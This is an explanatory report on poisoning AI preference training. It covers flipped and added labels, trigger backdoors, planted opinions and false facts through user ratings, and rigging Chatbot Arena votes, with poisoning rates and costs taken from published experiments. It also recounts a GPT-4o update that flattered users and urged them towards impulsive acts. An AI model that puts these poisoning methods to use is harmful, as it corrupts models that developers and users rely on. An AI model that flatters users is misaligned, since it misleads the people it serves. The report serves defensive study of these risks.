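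Mercor suffered a much larger breach in 2026. According to a personal blog (ajing, 2026), the stolen material includes a 211 GB production database, 939 GB of source code containing API keys, and an export of 84 workspaces with annotation tasks, scoring criteria, model outputs and human evaluations. The blog does not mention altered labels. However, the stolen files could help a later attacker by showing what the tasks look like and how Mercor scores them.

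Nobody has publicly documented a targeted attack on a deployed model through paid annotators, a vendor or a poisoned preference dataset. The backdoors and flipped subjects in the research literature come from experiments in which researchers poisoned their own copies of the data. The lack of documented attacks is some reassurance, but developers of commercial models seldom publish their labels or name their vendors, and a company that found poisoned labels would have little reason to announce it. The company could also miss a careful attack, because the false labels would look like carelessness or an unusual opinion.

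## How many false labels does it take to change a model?

No attack on a deployed model has been documented, so estimates of how many false labels one would take come from experiments and theory. In the experiments, attackers needed between 0.5% and 25% of the training data. Much of this range can be explained by how many honest labels the false ones had to outweigh.

### A majority among similar comparisons

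Take the warm and blunt answers again, and suppose a dataset contains 100 honest labels on comparisons of this kind, 73 for the warm answer and 27 for the blunt one. An attacker who flips 23 of the warm labels produces a tie, and one more flip puts the blunt answer ahead. An attacker who can only add labels needs 47, because an added label changes the difference between the two counts by one and a flipped label changes it by two. In general, if a share p of n honest labels favours the better answer, a tie takes

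n × (p − ½) flipped labels, or n × (2p − 1) added ones.

Only similar comparisons count towards n, so an attacker needs fewer false labels when the subject is rare in the dataset. If all 100,000 comparisons in a dataset were about tone in this way, the attacker would have to flip 23,000 labels. If only 1,000 were, the attacker would have to flip 230, or 0.23% of the dataset. The other 99,000 honest labels would give little protection because they are about something else.

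A secret trigger is a more extreme case. No honest annotator uses it, so n is zero for prompts that contain it. One false label still isn't enough, because the reward model has learned from thousands of honest labels how to score answers to similar prompts without the trigger. It needs enough false labels to learn that prompts with the trigger are an exception.

This is a simplification. A reward model does not sharply separate similar comparisons from dissimilar ones, so honest labels on neighbouring subjects also partly counteract the false ones. A narrow majority of blunt labels also achieves little. With 49 warm labels to 51 blunt ones, and β at 0.25 as in the earlier example, the two-answer policy gives the blunt answer only 54% of the time. The attacker would have to flip 46 of the original 100 labels to raise that to 98%. But some attackers may be content to weaken a preference, and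 ten flips would cut the warm answer's share from 98% to 89%.

### Poisoning the reward model

Rando and Tramèr measured the effect on the reward model and on the policy separately, which can show at which stage an attack fails. They added their trigger and reversed the labels in varying shares of the roughly 42,500 harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 dataset. They then trained reward models based on Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, and counted how often each reward model scored the safer answer higher.

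| Share of data poisoned | 7 billion parameters, no trigger | 7 billion parameters, trigger | 13 billion parameters, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

A poisoning rate of 0.5% means 212 comparisons, or about seven hours' work at two minutes each. This was enough to make the smaller reward model prefer the harmful answer on 57.5% of prompts with the trigger. At 5%, it did so on 72%, about as often as a clean reward model preferred the safe answer, so the preference was almost completely reversed. Doubling the poisoning rate from there added little.

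A developer who tested these reward models on ordinary prompts would not have noticed the poisoning, because their accuracy on those prompts didn't fall. The attacker's other choices made little difference. Six other triggers worked about as well, including one that was a single token (the unit of text a model reads, usually a word or part of one). Poisoning only the most harmful conversations, or only those about murder, gave no clear advantage at this stage. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, such targeting worked slightly worse than picking conversations at random.

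### Why the policy holds out longer

Rando and Tramèr then trained policies with these reward models. They gave each policy 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. The backdoor appeared only at a poisoning rate of 5%, ten times the rate that had changed the reward model, and grew stronger at 10%. One prompt asked whether it would be best to run over a person standing in front of the car who wouldn't move. With the trigger added, the larger model replied "Sorry, what was that?" when trained at a 4% poisoning rate and said yes when trained at 5%.

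The attacker's labels train the reward model directly but affect the policy only indirectly, because the policy learns from its own answers, which the attacker neither writes nor labels. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already shows sometimes. Suppose the starting model complies with one in a hundred harmful requests (an invented figure). At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, one pass through the prompts includes 212 with the trigger and produces about two harmful answers for the reward model to reward. At 5%, it produces about 21.

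More poison also made the reward model more confident in its reversed judgements. When it scores the harmful answer only slightly higher, the extra reward is small, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model can easily cancel it. Most prompts also contain no trigger and train the policy to refuse, and the refusals presumably carry over to prompts that do contain it.

Rando and Tramèr also assumed that the developer uses the same prompts for both stages, as Anthropic did. The InstructGPT team trained its policy on a separate set of prompts. With separate prompts, an annotator's trigger might never appear during reinforcement learning, in which case the policy would not learn to respond to it.

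Two variations succeeded at 3%. In one, the policy trained on the prompts twice instead of once, but the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. In the other, the attacker poisoned only the most harmful conversations about murder. This backdoor worked well on prompts about murder but had limited effect on other harmful subjects. That would be expected if false labels are counteracted mainly by honest labels on similar comparisons, though Rando and Tramèr didn't test this explanation directly.

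Reinforcement learning makes the attack harder, but it also seems to make a successful backdoor work more widely. Rando and Tramèr found that the backdoor extended to new prompts and subjects after reinforcement learning, but not when they only fine-tuned the model to imitate the preferred answers at the same poisoning rates of 5% and 10%.

The successful attacks may have been easier to notice than the scores suggest. On average, the policies' answers to prompts without the trigger were as harmless as before. But in the samples that Rando and Tramèr print, the models trained at 10% respond to such prompts with only an ellipsis. A reward model trained to recognise harm would penalise an ellipsis little, but a user would complain about getting no answer.

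### Attackers who can only choose labels

Rando and Tramèr's attacker writes prompts, which many annotators can't do. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who can only change labels. Its attack, RankPoison, is designed to make a model's answers longer, which would cost customers money because developers commonly charge by the token. It takes the comparisons in which the annotator preferred the shorter answer, leaves out those where a flip would do the most damage to safety training, and flips the labels on the remaining ones with the biggest difference in length.

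Wang and colleagues used an attack called RankPoison to flip 5% of the labels in a public safety dataset, then trained LLaMA-7B on the result. On 73.1% of test prompts, its answers were longer than those of a model trained on the original labels, and their average length rose from 63 tokens to 86. Flipping the same number of labels at random, among comparisons where the shorter answer had won, produced longer answers on only 57.1% of prompts. The random flips also raised the share of harmful answers more, from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% under RankPoison.

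The poisoned reward model had almost no preference for length. It scored the longer answer higher on 50.2% of test comparisons, up from 41.5% for the clean one. The honest labels had taught the clean model a mild preference for short answers, perhaps because refusals tend to be short. The attack removed that preference, which was enough to make the policy's answers more than a third longer.

An attacker who controls only the labels can also plant a backdoor, if the trigger already occurs in other people's prompts. Wang and colleagues used a common question word as the trigger. The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one to 70.2% of questions that began with this word and to 54.4% of other prompts. An ordinary word is much harder to spot than a strange string of characters, but the attacker cannot control who sets off the backdoor.

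Wang and colleagues describe their attacker as an annotator, but RankPoison searches the whole dataset and requires a clean reward model to identify which flips are safe. A vendor or a tampered training tool could do this, but an annotator sees only their own tasks. A lone annotator could carry out a cruder version by always choosing the longer response in close comparisons, which would be hard to distinguish from the existing length bias of honest annotators.

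Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked whether an attack like RankPoison could get the same result with fewer flips. A reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers, called features. The models they tested use between 3,072 and 5,120 of these, and what a reward model learns from a label depends on how the features of the two answers differ. If there are many more comparisons than features, the comparisons overlap in what they teach, and different sets of flips can have the same total effect. The attacker can then look for the cheapest set, which means finding the changes ζ that

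minimise Σ|ζᵢ|, subject to Φζ = Φζ₀

Here ζ₀ lists how the original attack changes each label, ζ lists the changes in an attack that needs fewer false labels, and each column of Φ holds the difference between the features of the two responses in one comparison. In theory, if the features stay fixed during training, any ζ that satisfies the equation leads to the same reward model as the original attack.

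Kusaka and colleagues applied this method to the 5% of labels that RankPoison flips and trained the models with DPO. It reduced the number of flips by 8% to 13% on a dataset of 73,907 comparisons and by 20% to 30% on one of 160,800, so the attacker could flip as few as 3.5% of the labels instead of 5%. It didn't reduce the number on a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, because the part used for training held fewer comparisons than the models had features.

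On the largest dataset, the original attack made one model's answers 55% longer, but the version with 30% fewer flips made them only 27% longer. The theory assumes that an attacker can change the probability of each label by any amount, but a real label must favor one answer or the other, and this rounding loses some of the effect. The theory also assumes that the attacker knows the features and has the entire dataset, so it again fits a vendor better than an annotator.

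### Attackers who also write the answers

People who publish datasets have more freedom. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) imagined an attacker who wants a model to praise or criticise a target, such as a soft-drink brand or refugees. They had a language model write answers that resembled the preferred ones in public datasets but mentioned the target in the desired tone, then added comparisons in which these answers were marked as preferred. They added 3,500 comparisons to one dataset (1% of its size) and 2,000 to a smaller one (4.6%).

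The false labels easily changed the reward models' rankings. On the smaller dataset, a clean reward model ranked the planted praise above the original winning answer 30.5% of the time, and a poisoned one did so 95.2% of the time. Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained an 11-billion-parameter policy with a simple form of reinforcement learning called Best-of-N. The policy generated 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model selected one, and the policy was trained on the selected answers. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 cases, where success meant that the planted opinion became more frequent and appeared in at least 10% of answers.

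Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve attempts to plant praise, the policy praised the target in at least 95% of its answers, whatever the question. Users would notice a chatbot that brings up a soft drink in every conversation, so a real attacker would probably want a weaker effect, or one limited to certain prompts.

This attacker had an advantage that an annotator lacks, because the poisoned answers also went into the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The policy had therefore already been trained to produce them. Whenever the fine-tuned policy mentioned the target in the right tone in more than 5.3% of its answers, the attack succeeded. This fits the explanation for Rando and Tramèr's results, because here the policy produced plenty of answers for the poisoned reward model to reinforce. Poisoning the reward model also mattered. When Baumgärtner and colleagues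 used a *clean* reward model to select among the poisoned policy's answers, it rarely selected the planted ones until they made up the majority.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared 21 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They rewrote the preferred answers in 3% of Anthropic's comparisons to mention one of four names or topics, and added a short everyday question to the prompts as the trigger. They then trained the models with DPO. When the trigger was present, Qwen-1.5-14B mentioned the planted subject 82 percentage points more often than a clean version did, averaged over the four subjects. For Yi-1.5-9B, the increase was less than one point. Without the trigger, nearly all the models behaved almost normally.

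Larger models were not reliably more resistant. The larger of the two Llama 2 models shifted by 12 points, compared with 67 for the smaller one, but the most vulnerable model overall was one of the three largest. The subject made as much difference as the model. At the same poisoning rate, Mistral mentioned a coffee chain 86 points more often and a car maker only 4 points more often. The poisoning rate that breaks a model therefore depends on both the model and the subject.

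*PoisonBench* also includes an attack that flips 5% of the labels, meant to make a model less helpful, truthful or honest, or worse at following instructions, when the trigger is present. Fu and colleagues describe the relationship between poisoning rate and effect as log-linear. This suggests that damage builds gradually and that no poisoning rate is entirely safe, whereas Rando and Tramèr saw their backdoor emerge rather suddenly.

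### RLHF against DPO

DPO skips the stage that hindered Rando and Tramèr's attack. It trains the policy directly on the labelled answers, so a false label makes the harmful answer more likely even if the policy would never have generated it. DPO should therefore be easier to poison.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues tested this in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025), using the same kind of backdoor and the same 42,537 comparisons on three models of about 7 billion parameters each. When they chose comparisons to poison at random, they needed to poison 4% to 5% of them, about as many as Rando and Tramèr needed with RLHF. They needed far fewer when they first trained a clean copy of the model and then poisoned the comparisons where it most strongly preferred the answer honest labellers had chosen. In these pairs, one answer is presumably clearly safe and the other clearly harmful,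 so reversing the label most directly contradicts what the model would otherwise learn.

Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned part of the data used to train Llama 2, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the model's answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, the model scored 2.26 when they poisoned a random 0.5% and 3.43 when they poisoned a random 4%. Poisoning a carefully chosen 0.5% gave 3.42, about the same as poisoning eight times as much data at random.

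This effect is often weaker in other conditions. After only two passes, the chosen 0.5% gave Llama 2 a score of 2.09, barely above the 1.99 from a random 0.5%. On Mistral, judged by a clean reward model instead of GPT-4, the chosen 0.5% had about a quarter of the effect of a chosen 4%, and 1% was much more effective. The attacker also needs the whole dataset and a clean copy of the target model. The best comparisons to poison for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for Mistral and Gemma, which shared 22% of theirs with each other. An annotator who doesn't know whose model they are training would find this attack very hard to carry out.

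Selecting clear-cut comparisons did not help Rando and Tramèr in the same way. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two stages of RLHF make such selection less effective. Wu's tests on reward models also gave a different result, with reversing the closest comparisons doing the most damage. This may be because Wu used no trigger and measured a reward model's scores, not a policy's answers.

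Without a trigger, the attack took many false labels even when the attacker chose carefully which ones to flip. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25% of the labels to match the effect of flipping half of them at random, and they call this impractical. This too fits the idea that false labels have to form a majority among similar comparisons, because an attacker who wants the model to be harmful on every prompt has to overcome the honest labels on every prompt.

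| Attack | What the attacker chooses | Training method | Poisoning rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | RLHF | 5%; 3% for one topic | Complies with harmful requests that contain the trigger |
| Wang and colleagues | Labels only | RLHF | 5% | Longer answers on 73% of prompts |
| Kusaka and colleagues | Labels only | DPO | 3.5% to 4.6% | Longer answers |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, with trigger | Prompts and labels | DPO | 0.5% if chosen, 4% to 5% at random | More harmful answers when the trigger is present |
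| Pathmanathan and colleagues, no trigger | Labels only | DPO | 25% if chosen, 50% at random | More harmful answers in general |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Answers and labels | RLHF (Best-of-N) | 1% or 4.6% | Planted opinion in 18 of 24 cases |
| Fu and colleagues, planted names | Prompts and answers | DPO | 3% | Subject appears 1 to 82 points more often |

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) use theory to reach a different view of DPO. Their attacker adds invented comparisons until training produces something close to a target policy. They calculate how many comparisons this takes under RLHF and under DPO. Their results suggest that the further the target is from the starting model, the more strongly DPO tends to stay near the starting model compared with RLHF, which would make DPO better at resisting the most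 drastic changes.

Pathmanathan and colleagues asked how little poisoned data makes a model give harmful answers, while Nika and colleagues asked how much it takes to impose a complete policy. Their theory also covers only simple reward functions and policies, and it assumes that the attacker knows the setting fully and can invent any pair of answers they need. Pathmanathan and colleagues didn't compare the methods side by side in their experiments. They took their figure for RLHF from Rando and Tramèr and quoted it as 3% to 4%, when the general figure was 5%.

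DPO is probably the easier of the two methods to backdoor, since the false labels train the policy directly. But the evidence for a tenfold difference comes from attacks that require far more access than an annotator has. Against random poisoning, which is closer to what one annotator could do, the two methods look about equally robust.

### Share of the data or number of labels

All these results give the amount of poisoned data as a share of the dataset. Collecting more honest labels makes attacks harder if their success depends on that share, but not if the attacker needs only a fixed number of poisoned examples.

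Theory mostly supports the view that the share of false labels is what matters. Nika and colleagues' estimates depend on the size of the existing dataset. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) take this to mean that the amount of poisoned data must grow in proportion to the dataset. Their own study covered flipped labels and a simplified form of DPO. They noticed that a flip changes the training signal by the same amount however firmly the model already favours one answer. In the example at the start, where the model scored A above B by 1, a label for A pushed with a strength of 0.27 and a label for B pushed the other way with a strength of 0.73, so swapping one for the other changes the push by 1. If the gap were 3, the strengths would be 0.05 and 0.95, which also add up to 1.

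Each flip is thus a fixed step in a fixed direction, and the attacker needs a set of steps that adds up to the desired change. Finding the smallest such set is a hard computational problem in general, and sometimes no set exists. Yang and colleagues prove that the number of flips must be at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

where ‖g‖ measures how strongly the honest data pulls the model away from the attacker's target. This pull is a sum over all the comparisons. Doubling the honest data therefore roughly doubles the pull, and with it the minimum number of flips.

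The best evidence for a fixed number comes from pretraining, the earlier stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on text that contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text.

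This result is only suggestive for preference data, because pretraining uses no labels or reward model and the attacker writes the whole document. Souly and colleagues repeated the test in a setting closer to preference training, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

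But the clean data they varied consisted of harmless instructions. For every poisoned example, they included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The ratio of honest to poisoned data among similar examples therefore never changed, and extra harmless data made no difference, as the formula at the start of the section would predict. A company that doubles its preference dataset normally doubles the honest labels on harmful prompts too, and this test doesn't cover that case.

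The two views therefore conflict less than they seem to. An attacker who wants to overturn a common preference has to match the number of honest labels supporting it, which grows with the dataset. An attacker who uses a trigger, or targets a subject that hardly anyone else raises, faces few opposing labels however large the dataset becomes, so a roughly fixed number of false labels may be enough.

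Reinforcement learning complicates this, because the share of prompts with the trigger also affects how much the policy trains on it. Rando and Tramèr think the share matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. Two passes at 3% trained the policy on more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor. This is limited evidence, because the second pass only repeated the same prompts and the dataset size never changed.

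The practical difference is large. On the two bigger datasets that Kusaka and colleagues used, 5% comes to

- 3,695 labels out of 73,907, or 123 hours of work at two minutes per comparison;
- 8,040 labels out of 160,800, or 268 hours.

One full-time annotator could produce the smaller number of false labels in about three weeks and the larger in just under seven, if a vendor let one person do a twentieth of the work. If the roughly 2,100 labels that were enough for Rando and Tramèr were enough for a dataset of any size, the attacker would need only 2.9% of the first dataset and 1.3% of the second. For a dataset of a million comparisons, the attacker would need 50,000 false labels if the required share stays at 5%, but 2,100 if the required number stays the same. None of the experiments on preference labels described here varied the size of the dataset enough to show which assumption is closer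 to the truth.

### From test models to commercial ones

The models in these experiments are small and no longer new, and none of those trained on poisoned preferences had more than 14 billion parameters. Within that range, vulnerability did not consistently rise or fall with size, so there is no trend to extrapolate to the much larger models that companies sell.

The results are also not fully independent, because Rando and Tramèr, Pathmanathan and colleagues, Baumgärtner and colleagues, Fu and colleagues, and Kusaka and colleagues all used parts of Anthropic's 2022 dataset. Its labels are noisy, and its answers come from models that nobody uses any more. We can't tell from these data whether experts' labels on difficult questions would be easier to poison, because fewer people work on each subject, or harder, because careful annotators disagree less.

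Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer does not check for false labels, and in the other experiments the poisoned data also went straight into training. Even a simple check would change how many false labels an attacker needs. With a majority vote of three annotators, attackers with 5% of the accounts would have two of the votes on only 0.7% of comparisons, though they would win some others when honest annotators happened to agree with them. Rando and Tramèr point out that checks are harder when a developer automatically adds feedback from millions of users.

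In other ways, the experiments may make attacks look harder than they are. Rando and Tramèr had to work with prompts and answers that other people had collected for other models. A real annotator could write prompts to suit the model under attack, see how it responds and adjust.

A developer might also remove a backdoor by accident in later training. Souly and colleagues planted one that made a model switch from English to German, and further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened it. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the training set, in ways they couldn't explain. Preference training usually comes late, though. Amazon ran RLHF last for Rufus-Air, and in that order no later stage would weaken a backdoor planted during RLHF.

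## Can ordinary users and public voters manipulate training?

A chatbot user needs only an account to try to manipulate training, whereas nearly all the attackers described so far needed a job as an annotator, control of a company's software, or a dataset that developers wanted to download. In small experiments, one simulated user changed a model's behaviour with a few hundred ratings, although the effect was mostly much weaker when the model answered freely. Whether this would work on a commercial chatbot is unknown.

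### How clicks and votes become training data

ChatGPT users can rate answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. ChatGPT also occasionally shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better, as Cai and Li (2025) describe in *Users as Annotators*. Each choice is the same kind of preference label that a paid annotator would provide, but the user is unpaid.

Public comparison sites collect the same kind of label. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names. Arena ranks the models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, people can vote as often as they like, and Arena may add their conversations to public datasets and share them with companies developing models.

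Training was an intended use of this data early on. When LMSYS (2023), the research group behind the site, released conversations from over 13,000 users, it suggested that others could use them for RLHF. Under LMSYS's policy (2024), developers that tested an unreleased model on the site received samples of up to 20% of the votes. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gives no percentage but says Arena shares conversation data with such developers to help them improve their models.

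Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, judging by how often their models appeared. They also trained models on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. Raising its share from zero to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark drawn from Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%. This makes the data look valuable, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the votes from that of the prompts. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them.)

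Unlike paid annotators, users have signed no contract and passed no screening test. Cai and Li point out that golden questions don't work on them either, because users write their own prompts, and a company can't require them to judge the same pair twice. The company could close a dishonest user's account, but someone with a free account loses little.

In some ways, users are better placed than paid annotators to judge answers. They know what they wanted, while InstructGPT's annotators had to guess what a stranger had meant. They also have less reason to click carelessly, since they aren't paid to rate answers and can ignore the buttons. But users choose the subject as well as judge the answers, and Casper and colleagues saw that combination as an opening for malicious annotators.

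### How honest users helped to make GPT-4o flatter them

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that turned out to flatter people. According to OpenAI, it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company noticed the problem over the weekend and, late on Sunday, changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

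OpenAI believes that the new reward based on users' ratings, together with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.5 above a flattering one, and the users' signal scores the flattering one 1 point higher. If the users' signal has a weight of 20%, the candid answer still leads by

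0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

At a weight of 40%, the candid answer trails by 0.1. With β at 0.25 and the two-answer policy from earlier, its share is 88% without the users' signal, 69% at the lower weight and 40% at the higher one, even though nobody's opinion of either answer has changed.

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's explanation was only an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so it isn't clear how much the ratings contributed.

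Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The trial measured thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and usage patterns. If people tend to reward flattery, they will do so in the trial as well as in the training data, so the trial was badly suited to catching the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch check for flattery and released the update based on the users' response. It has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when such trials look good.

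This episode is good evidence that public ratings can help change a model that, by OpenAI's count, 500 million people used each week. But OpenAI describes no attacker, and a preference shared by many honest users has much more influence than one person with an account, so the episode is weak evidence about manipulation.

### Planting a false claim with prompts and ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what one attacker could do by writing prompts and rating the answers, without being able to edit them. To teach the model an invented fact, the attacker writes a prompt containing a true statement and a false one and asks the model to pick between them at random. The attacker then gives false answers a thumbs-up and true ones a thumbs-down. The prompt has to include the false statement because the model would never state it otherwise, and the attacker would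 have nothing to reward.

The random choice produces enough bad answers to reward, whereas a shortage of them limited Rando and Tramèr's attack. It also keeps the model from always giving the bad answer, in which case rewarding that answer would have little effect. GPT-5 picked the false statement 43% of the time. Of two open models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 did so 47% of the time and Zephyr 68%. The researchers didn't retrain GPT-5, so its result shows only that a strong model will follow such an instruction.

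The researchers retrained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 rated answers. The simulated attacker supplied 200 of these, and a public preference dataset represented honest users' feedback. In one test, the attacker wanted the model to accept that an invented animal, the wag, lives in Africa. In others, the target was fake financial news or code with a security flaw.

| Planted content | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open questions, after |
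|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 5% | 51% or 65% | Original answers returned |
| Fake financial news | 34% | 81% | Original answers returned |
| Insecure code | – | 53% | 60% |

The higher figure for the invented animal comes from a version of the attack whose prompt also contains the question a later user might ask. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the attack.

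The multiple-choice results are weaker than they look, because each question offered two options and a model guessing at random would choose the false one half the time. A rise from 5% to 51% means the model no longer favoured the true statement, and 65% is a fairly mild preference for the false one. The question also contains the false claim, so the model only has to select it.

The attack on facts mostly failed on open questions, where the model has to produce the claim itself. Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples with 10% to 40% of them poisoned, and the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time, but an ordinary user is unlikely to supply half of all feedback.

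The limited access seems to have weakened the attack. When the researchers put false answers directly into the training data, as the publisher of a dataset could, the model chose the planted claim in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of its answers to open questions.

Insecure code was the exception. With only 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's programs left out a routine check that protects the connection to a website. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new concept. In the examples they print, the training and test prompts ask for code that contacts the same website, so the effect might not extend to other programs. This is still the most worrying result, because the program runs normally and a user may never notice the missing check.

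The attack was also weaker with DPO. Hillel and colleagues report 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones, though their wording leaves it unclear whether the 11% is the rate or the increase. They call these results comparable to KTO's, which seems generous because KTO reached 51% to 65% on the same kind of test.

### From a small experiment to a commercial chatbot

In the news test, 100 poisoned ratings still brought the false option to 73% when the researchers mixed them with 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. But the extra ordinary data concerned other subjects, as in Souly and colleagues' test, so the result doesn't settle the dispute over which matters more.

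A commercial service would dilute the attack much further. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users rated one answer a week (an invented rate), OpenAI would receive 500,000 ratings a week. The attacker's 200 would be 0.04% of that total, compared with about 1% in the experiment's most diluted dataset. But one person can submit 200 ratings in an evening or two, and someone with several accounts could submit many more.

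Hillel and colleagues used only open-weight models and say commercial systems may have safeguards they can't evaluate. Outsiders also don't know which ratings a company trains on, how it filters them or how much weight it gives them. A prompt that asks for a random choice between two scripted statements looks odd, and a filter for such prompts might stop this version of the attack. The researchers told major developers about the weakness, but their experiments can't show whether any deployed chatbot has it.

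### Rigging votes on Chatbot Arena

Most research on dishonest public voters concerns rankings. A high place on Arena is good publicity, so a company has a reason to want more votes for its own model or fewer for a competitor's. The site hides the models' names until after the vote, so a dishonest voter first has to work out which model wrote each answer.

Identifying which model wrote an anonymous answer turned out to be easy. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested 22 models. Asking a model for its identity revealed its family more than 90% of the time, but Arena already discards votes when an answer names the model. The researchers therefore collected many answers to the same prompts and trained a simple classifier on the words each model used. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier recognised most models with over 95% accuracy.

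The researchers then simulated a cheating voter on a copy of Arena's records containing about 1.7 million real votes. The simulated voter cast a vote only when the classifier identified the target model.

| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts the cheat has to send |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

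The number of prompts is so much larger because the site picks two models at a time from more than a hundred, so the target seldom appears. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to use comparisons that don't include the target. The Bradley-Terry formula fits all the scores together, so every vote also affects models that weren't in that comparison. If the target ranks just below model X, a false vote for model Y over X lowers X's score and may let the target overtake it.

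With 20,000 votes and full knowledge of the models' names, this method raised the target by about ten places on average, while voting only on the target raised it by four. The target rose five places or more even when it never appeared. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models and an imperfect classifier, the target rose about five places on average when the attacker had the past votes, and about three when the attacker had only the public scores. Min and colleagues say that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a ranking.

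Countermeasures mainly make cheating more expensive. Building the classifier cost about $440, according to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, and attacking a site without defences would cost almost nothing more. If the site required a login and limited each account to 100 prompts, moving a model from second to first place would take 450 accounts. If it also ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would have to prepare the classifier for each new prompt at about $2.20, or $99,000 for the same move. This estimate may be too high, because Min and colleagues' classifier still worked on prompts that weren't in its training data.

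A site can also look for people whose votes differ from everyone else's. This catches a cheat who votes at random when the target model is absent, but not one who copies the public ranking on those comparisons. Arena could publish slightly altered scores to expose copying, but this would make the public ranking less accurate. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that strongly contradicted the existing scores, and their attack still raised the target model six or seven places under the strictest filter.

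Arena said in January 2025, at the time of *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, that it knew of no attempt to rig the ranking. It already had bot protection and limits on how fast people could vote, and was adding logins and further bot checks. Bot protection may not be enough, since *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports sending 100 automated prompts to the live site and getting past its checks. In the paper's simulations, rankings changed substantially when a cheat supplied 10% of the votes.

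### Why a rigged ranking is not a poisoned model

All these results concern rankings, and they reveal little about how a model would behave after training on the rigged votes. To promote a model, a voter has to know which answer it wrote, but the content of the answer doesn't matter. A voter who wants to influence training can instead choose any answer that, for example, praises a certain product, whichever model wrote it, so hiding the models' names doesn't protect against this.

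Votes cast to promote a model would be a rather ineffective way to poison training data. They reward whatever the model said on many unrelated subjects, so a developer who trained on them would at most shift its own model towards the promoted model's general style. Honest votes on similar answers would counteract that shift. The 3,127 votes that took a model from fifth to first place were also less than 0.2% of the 1.7 million in the simulation.

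A voter who tries to manipulate training can't be sure that a developer will receive their votes. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on a model before it considers the rating stable, and its 2024 policy allowed it to share a fifth of a model's votes with the developer. If Arena stopped at 1,000 votes and shared that fifth, someone who had cast a tenth of the votes would have about 20 in the developer's sample. Votes can also reach developers through public datasets, but the voter can't choose which votes are included.

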